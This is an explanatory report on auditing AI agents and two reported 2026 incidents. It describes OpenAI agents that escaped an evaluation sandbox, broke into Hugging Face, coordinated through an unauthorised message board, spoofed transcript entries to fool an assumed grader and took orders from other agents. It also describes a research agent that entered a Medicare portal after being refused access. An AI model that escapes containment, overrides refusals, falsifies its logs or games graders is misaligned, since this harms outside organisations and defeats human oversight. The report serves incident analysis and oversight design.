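Even a careful approver can miss a problem that arises from an agent's series of actions. Three employees could each approve four of the twelve reminders without knowing about the other eight. An approver could also read a harmless email without learning that the agent had opened 300 records to write it. Approvers need to see how many reminders the customer has already received and how many records the agent has opened. For the reminders, a limit of one per customer per week would be simpler, since software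 can enforce it without anyone's approval.

Bengio and colleagues describe an alternative from OpenAI, a ledger where users check an agent's actions afterwards so the agent doesn't have to wait at each step. This suits payment reminders but not disclosures of medical records, which the company can't undo. Amazon's cloud division recommends starting with mandatory human oversight and designing systems that automatically reduce their autonomy when they detect a security event. The email agent could then send routine reminders on its own but go back to asking for approval after a blocked attempt.

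### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had instructed them to attack only an assigned target, and only through one specified weakness. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical account of the events and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, covers what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

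Investigators had far more evidence than most companies would have about their own agents.

| Record | What it helped to settle | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which nobody had authorised | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it |
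| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | About 700 agents joined the attack. Some 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Most lack a little activity, none gives times for single actions, and at least 96 contain falsified entries |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Staff had warnings on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Staff didn't recognise the full significance of the first two |
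| Hugging Face's own investigation | The intruder had used some of the same credentials and the same outside account that OpenAI found | The companies didn't match their findings until 20 July |

A log doesn't show what is missing from it, so the investigators compared the transcripts with the messages on the board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of those agents' activity on the board. They also estimated when individual actions took place and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

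The falsified entries are a harder problem. Many agents assumed in their reasoning that an automatic grader would read their transcripts, and some found ways to make a transcript display one command while another ran. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved that false output. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

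#### How firmly the records establish motive

The order of events is fairly certain because investigators can compare thousands of messages and actions, but the agents' motives are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label every reason it found. It labelled 97 of them as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited a wish to help other agents.

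These labels overlap, with almost four per agent. When the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators found these two motives hard to separate and didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

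They nevertheless conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the grader, not stealing answers. The agents' actions support this, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for but kept spending most of their effort on making those answers look legitimate. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using a grader that read transcripts, which explains a great deal of work that would otherwise seem pointless.

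A stronger test would rerun the agents with something changed, for example by telling them that nobody would grade their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. The evidence is therefore good for claims about the agents as a group but weak for claims about any particular agent.

The evidence is clearer that many agents had information showing the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. These statements matter more to an auditor than a precise motive because they show that the instructions had reached the agents and that a clearer prohibition might not have been enough.

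#### Orders without authority

The agents also assigned one another work. Nine of 30 sampled agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. The agents developed rules for vetoes, though one announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys for signing messages, after one accidentally impersonated another.

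A signature proves which agent sent an order, but not that the agent had any right to give it. No person had given any of these agents authority over Hugging Face's systems, so an auditor could follow a chain of correctly signed orders from agent to agent and find no valid permission at the end.

The AI that analysed the records also had trouble with this. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A second AI review suggested that the first review may have overstated how serious this was, partly because other agents had approved the change. A company that lets one agent approve another's actions needs to trace that approval to a person who had the authority to give it.

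#### Warnings and the decision to resume

OpenAI's staff had much of the evidence before the attack. On 27 June, they traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had failed under heavy use, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within four days.

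Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or its significance at the time. People approved the restart, but evidence that could have changed their decision hadn't reached everyone who needed it.

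Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the same outside account and an OpenAI server name. Each company had part of the evidence, and they needed to share only a few details to connect it.

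#### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and almost all their evidence comes from 7 July onwards. They couldn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. They say they noted any redaction by OpenAI that removed something important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

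A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that these terms were too restrictive for an independent investigation, and wanted the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents has, by law if necessary. The objection is strongest for the questions that OpenAI excluded. The company did supply more data on the agents' behaviour each time the investigators pointed out a gap, and the investigators disclosed the remaining gaps in their report.

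### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered parts of an Australian government website without permission. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, the agent reached public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

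The task and the agent's first requests were lawful. The trouble began after the portal refused the agent access to certain information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". An auditor would therefore need to see the refused requests as well as the successful ones, because the successful ones alone could look like ordinary research.

It took 97 days for the public to hear about it.

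| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds out | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports it to the government's cybersecurity centre | 5 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it in New York | 8 |

The first delay was a failure to detect the access. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had led the company to review its models' earlier activity. OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct what had happened in June, but nothing in them had prompted anyone to look. An alert for runs in which an agent is repeatedly refused access and then gets in might have caught the case within a day, though it would also flag agents that had only corrected a mistyped address. The portal's logs may also have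 contained evidence, and the Australian government has asked its taskforce to find out why nobody noticed the intrusion.

The following 30 days are harder to excuse. *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese account by Mynavi News of reporting by BetaNews, gives the date of OpenAI's discovery. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and didn't mention the incident. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agent had accessed, since its review also found activity on other Australian government sites. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Its statement to Information Age explains what the agent was doing but gives no reason for the delay.

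OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox that, according to Mynavi News, researchers use to report security weaknesses. Services Australia took five days to pass the message to the cybersecurity centre. A minister heard about it that week, and the prime minister's office heard at the weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra, so OpenAI is not to blame for all of the lost time.

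Albanese criticised OpenAI for a three-month delay, counted from the access itself. Data breach laws such as the GDPR usually count from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, which would make the delay one month. They also generally cover only personal data, and the agent isn't known to have reached any. A rule that counts from discovery gives a company little reason to detect breaches sooner, so it works best alongside a duty to monitor.

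All of these delays could have been shortened without understanding the model. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but the government had to rely on the company whose agent had caused the problem for much of its information. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to reduce that dependence. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so that a site can verify where they come from. If research agents had done the same and the portal had checked signatures, the Australian government could have identified the visitor from its own logs in June and contacted OpenAI first.
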